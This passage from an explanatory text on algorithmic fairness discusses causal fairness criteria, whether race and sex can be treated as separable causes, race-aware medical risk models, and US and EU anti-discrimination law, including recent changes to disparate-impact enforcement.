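Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences*, proved that when a college follows a causal fairness criterion, everyone who values academic preparation and diversity, or is neutral about either, would almost always prefer another available policy. Under one prominent criterion, the college often has to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give this as one of two serious objections to causal criteria.

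A criterion about individuals can lead to a lottery. Suppose the college sees only test scores and can't tell exactly what each applicant would have scored in another group. An applicant who scored 60 might have scored 60, 70 or 80. The criterion then requires the chance of admission at 60 to equal the average chance over those three scores. If the highest chance at any score is 90%, the chances at the scores those applicants might have had must also average 90%. None can be higher, so each must be exactly 90%. The same argument then applies to each of those scores, and so on, until every score connected in this way has the same chance of admission.

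Kusner and colleagues' insurer avoids this result because the model assigns each driver a single counterfactual value, the actual value plus or minus 2. A useful rule therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check, since nobody sees the same person in two groups.

The result about preferable policies is less damaging than the one about the lottery, because it relies on counting academic preparation as a benefit, and someone who thinks that unequal schools have corrupted preparation may not accept that. The same person can hardly welcome a lottery, which ignores talent and effort as well as preparation.

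### Is sex or race a separable cause?

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the diagrams themselves. Causal models assume *modularity*, meaning that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. A diagram with arrows out of "sex" therefore assumes that sex would remain the same trait even if its effects changed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is false, because much of what the diagrams treat as effects of sex, such as the roles people expect women to fill, is part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask how a chess bishop would fare if it moved like a rook, because its moves make it a bishop. In the fire service example, exclusion from volunteer stations may be part of what it means to be a woman in that town. If so, "Maria as a man, with the same background" doesn't describe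 a definite person. We would first have to decide which ways of treating women are wrong, and we can't learn that from the diagram.

Traag and Waltman acknowledge the difficulty. They ask whether imagining a man as a woman should also mean changing his clothes and hairstyle. But they say that similar puzzles arise for other causes, such as whether a paper is interdisciplinary, and that researchers should handle them carefully instead of giving up.

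The seriousness of the objection depends on what the comparison changes. Experimenters can change the name on a résumé and count the callbacks without settling what race is, because they alter only what the employer sees. Counterfactual fairness requires working out how a person's whole life would have gone in another group, and the objection is hard to answer in that case.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) holds a person's race fixed, instead of imagining it changed, and considers what different starting conditions would have led to a better outcome for that person. Its experiments on the law school data indicate that this approach can lead to different verdicts on the same models.

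### Race in medical predictions

In medicine, the favourable decision usually goes to people who need it, so an accurate use of race can help the patients whom a race-blind model overlooks. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied diabetes with data on 18,000 US adults from a national health survey. They took from earlier research the estimate that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. They then compared a model that uses only age and body mass index (BMI) with one that also uses race and ethnicity. Two hypothetical patients illustrate the difference:

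| | Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk without race | 1.15% | 1.9% |
| Actual rate among such patients | Nearly 2% | 1.3% |
| Advice without race | No screening | Screening |
| Advice with race | Screening | No screening |

Leaving race out would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients although they would probably benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients although they would probably be better off without it. Both hypothetical patients are close to the threshold, so each loses only a little from the wrong advice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that using race may encourage the belief that racial differences are biological, which is a reason to leave it out.

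Group criteria have drawbacks here too. With a single risk threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 93% of Asian and 76% of White patients. To equalize those rates, they would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for White patients. Doctors would then screen a White patient with a 1% risk but not an Asian patient with a 2% risk.

Counterfactual fairness would be even worse. If poverty caused by discrimination raises a patient's risk, a counterfactually fair score must exclude that increase, so the patient gets less care because the illness has an unjust cause.

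The diabetes result also depends on the label. The survey includes laboratory tests that can detect undiagnosed diabetes, while a model trained on medical records may learn only from diagnoses. Menke, Casagrande and colleagues (2015) used the same survey in *Prevalence of and Trends in Diabetes Among Adults in the United States* and estimated that 51% of Asian adults with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 36% of all adults with diabetes.

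Suppose an Asian patient's real risk of diabetes is 2% and that of a White patient of the same age and BMI is 1.2%. If doctors diagnose half of the Asian cases and two-thirds of the White ones, a race-aware model trained on diagnoses estimates 1.0% and 0.8%, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 percentage points to 0.2. If doctors instead diagnose 90% of the White cases, the White patient's estimate rises to 1.08%, and including race lowers the Asian patient's score relative to the White patient's. The case for using race in a diabetes model is therefore strong when the label comes from blood tests and much weaker when it comes from diagnoses.

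Using race can also correct for errors in a model's other inputs. Suppose 20% of Black patients and 20% of White patients have a family history of a cancer, which raises their risk from 1% to 4%. Doctors record every White patient's history but only half of the Black patients' histories. Among patients with no recorded history, the risk is 1% for White patients and 1.33% for Black patients, because some of the Black patients have a family history that doctors didn't record. A race-blind model gives both groups the same score and underestimates the Black patients' risk.

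Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found this pattern in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. Among 77,836 adults who had no colorectal cancer at the start of the study, reported family history predicted the cancer better for White participants than for Black participants. A race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening. Collecting better family histories would address the problem more directly, but a hospital can't quickly fill in the histories it lacks.

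### What US law permits

In hiring, US law doesn't let an employer use race merely because it improves accuracy. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to make decisions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes a narrow exception for jobs that truly require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race. Since 1991, the statute has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, by group. This rules out many of the remedies discussed so far, including the different cutoffs that separation often needs and scores that compare people only with members of their own race.

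The law has also restricted neutral rules with unequal effects, under the doctrine of *disparate impact*. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often, and neither was significantly related to performance in the job. The Supreme Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

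1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

This resembles a path-specific criterion. Traag and Waltman describe *Griggs* as a case of diploma bias that produced a racial disparity. The route from race through schooling to hiring was unjustified because the diploma had little to do with the work. If the work had required a diploma, the company could have kept the requirement, however unjust the schools. An employer who hires 600 qualified people from A and 400 from B therefore has a good defence. The law is closer to careers open to talents than to the view that discounts merit when its causes are unjust.

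### Job-relatedness needs a valid measure of merit

The defence is only as reliable as the employer's evidence about who does the job well. A model that copies the managers who overlooked a quarter of B's qualified people predicts those managers' ratings perfectly, so it looks job-related. A worker might propose the model that is right about everyone, but it matches the ratings less closely, so it looks less effective. Biased ratings can therefore defeat the worker's claim at the second and third steps.

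Federal agencies anticipated part of this problem in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). Under these guidelines, an employer who justifies a test by its correlation with job performance should consider whether the performance measure is biased. Supervisors' ratings need particular care because they are subjective. The employer should check every measure for factors that would unfairly alter any group's scores, especially when measured performance differs significantly between groups. Supervisors also shouldn't use the test scores when rating employees, because the scores would then influence the ratings they are supposed to predict.

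These instructions are sensible, but they don't explain how to detect bias when the ratings are the only record. The guidelines also let employers use lateness, absence and length of service without a full job analysis if they can show that these measures matter to the job. Each can be recorded accurately and still penalize people who live far from work or whose colleagues harass them.

The statistical standard is modest too. A correlation generally meets it if chance would produce one at least that large no more than one time in 20. In a study of 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 meets the standard, although it is too weak to help choose between two applicants. The guidelines therefore call for close review when a weak correlation from a large study accompanies a large adverse impact.

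### The 2025 executive order and its aftermath

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). Its stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the grounds that it pushes employers to balance their workforces by race and keeps them from hiring on merit. The order made or started several changes:

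- It revoked presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's rules under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money.
- It told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including those in Title VII.
- It told officials to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that relied on the doctrine.
- It told the Attorney General to begin repealing similar Title VI rules at other agencies and to consider whether federal law overrides state ones.

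An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII remained in force. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI rules in December 2025. In June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional, and that disparate impact should lead to liability only where it points to likely intentional discrimination. The office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and condemn only practices with no plausible link to the job.

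According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and asked for it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law.

Federal enforcement has nevertheless largely stopped. Epstein Becker Green reports that the EEOC has ended investigations that rely on disparate impact, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases too. The EEOC's agenda includes rescinding the 1978 guidelines, though according to the National Law Review the agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't itself change the law. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending employers' reports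 on the make-up of their workforces, which would make unequal results harder to notice. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires selection methods to be job-related.

Both sides of this dispute say they want employers to hire on merit. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends disparate-impact law for that reason in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She thinks the right question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the burden of proving that it does. The office counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates a test with job performance, and argues that such burdens tempt employers to avoid lawsuits by considering race.

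The practical disagreement is therefore about who must show that a measure of merit is valid. The cost of showing this is a problem, especially for small firms. But a model trained on prejudiced managers' ratings has a plausible link to the job, so under the new reading an employer could use it without checking the ratings. The employer would still have a business reason to look for the capable people it overlooks, but much less of a legal one.

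### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but its test for neutral rules is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's. The employer must show that the rule is necessary for a legitimate aim, even if nothing suggests an intention to discriminate. The *Kalliri* case (2017) concerned a Greek requirement that all police recruits be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that some police work takes physical strength, but said that strength doesn't necessarily depend on height and that the police could test physical ability directly. The court has also refused to let accuracy justify the explicit use of sex in insurance. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices when reliable statistics showed different risks.
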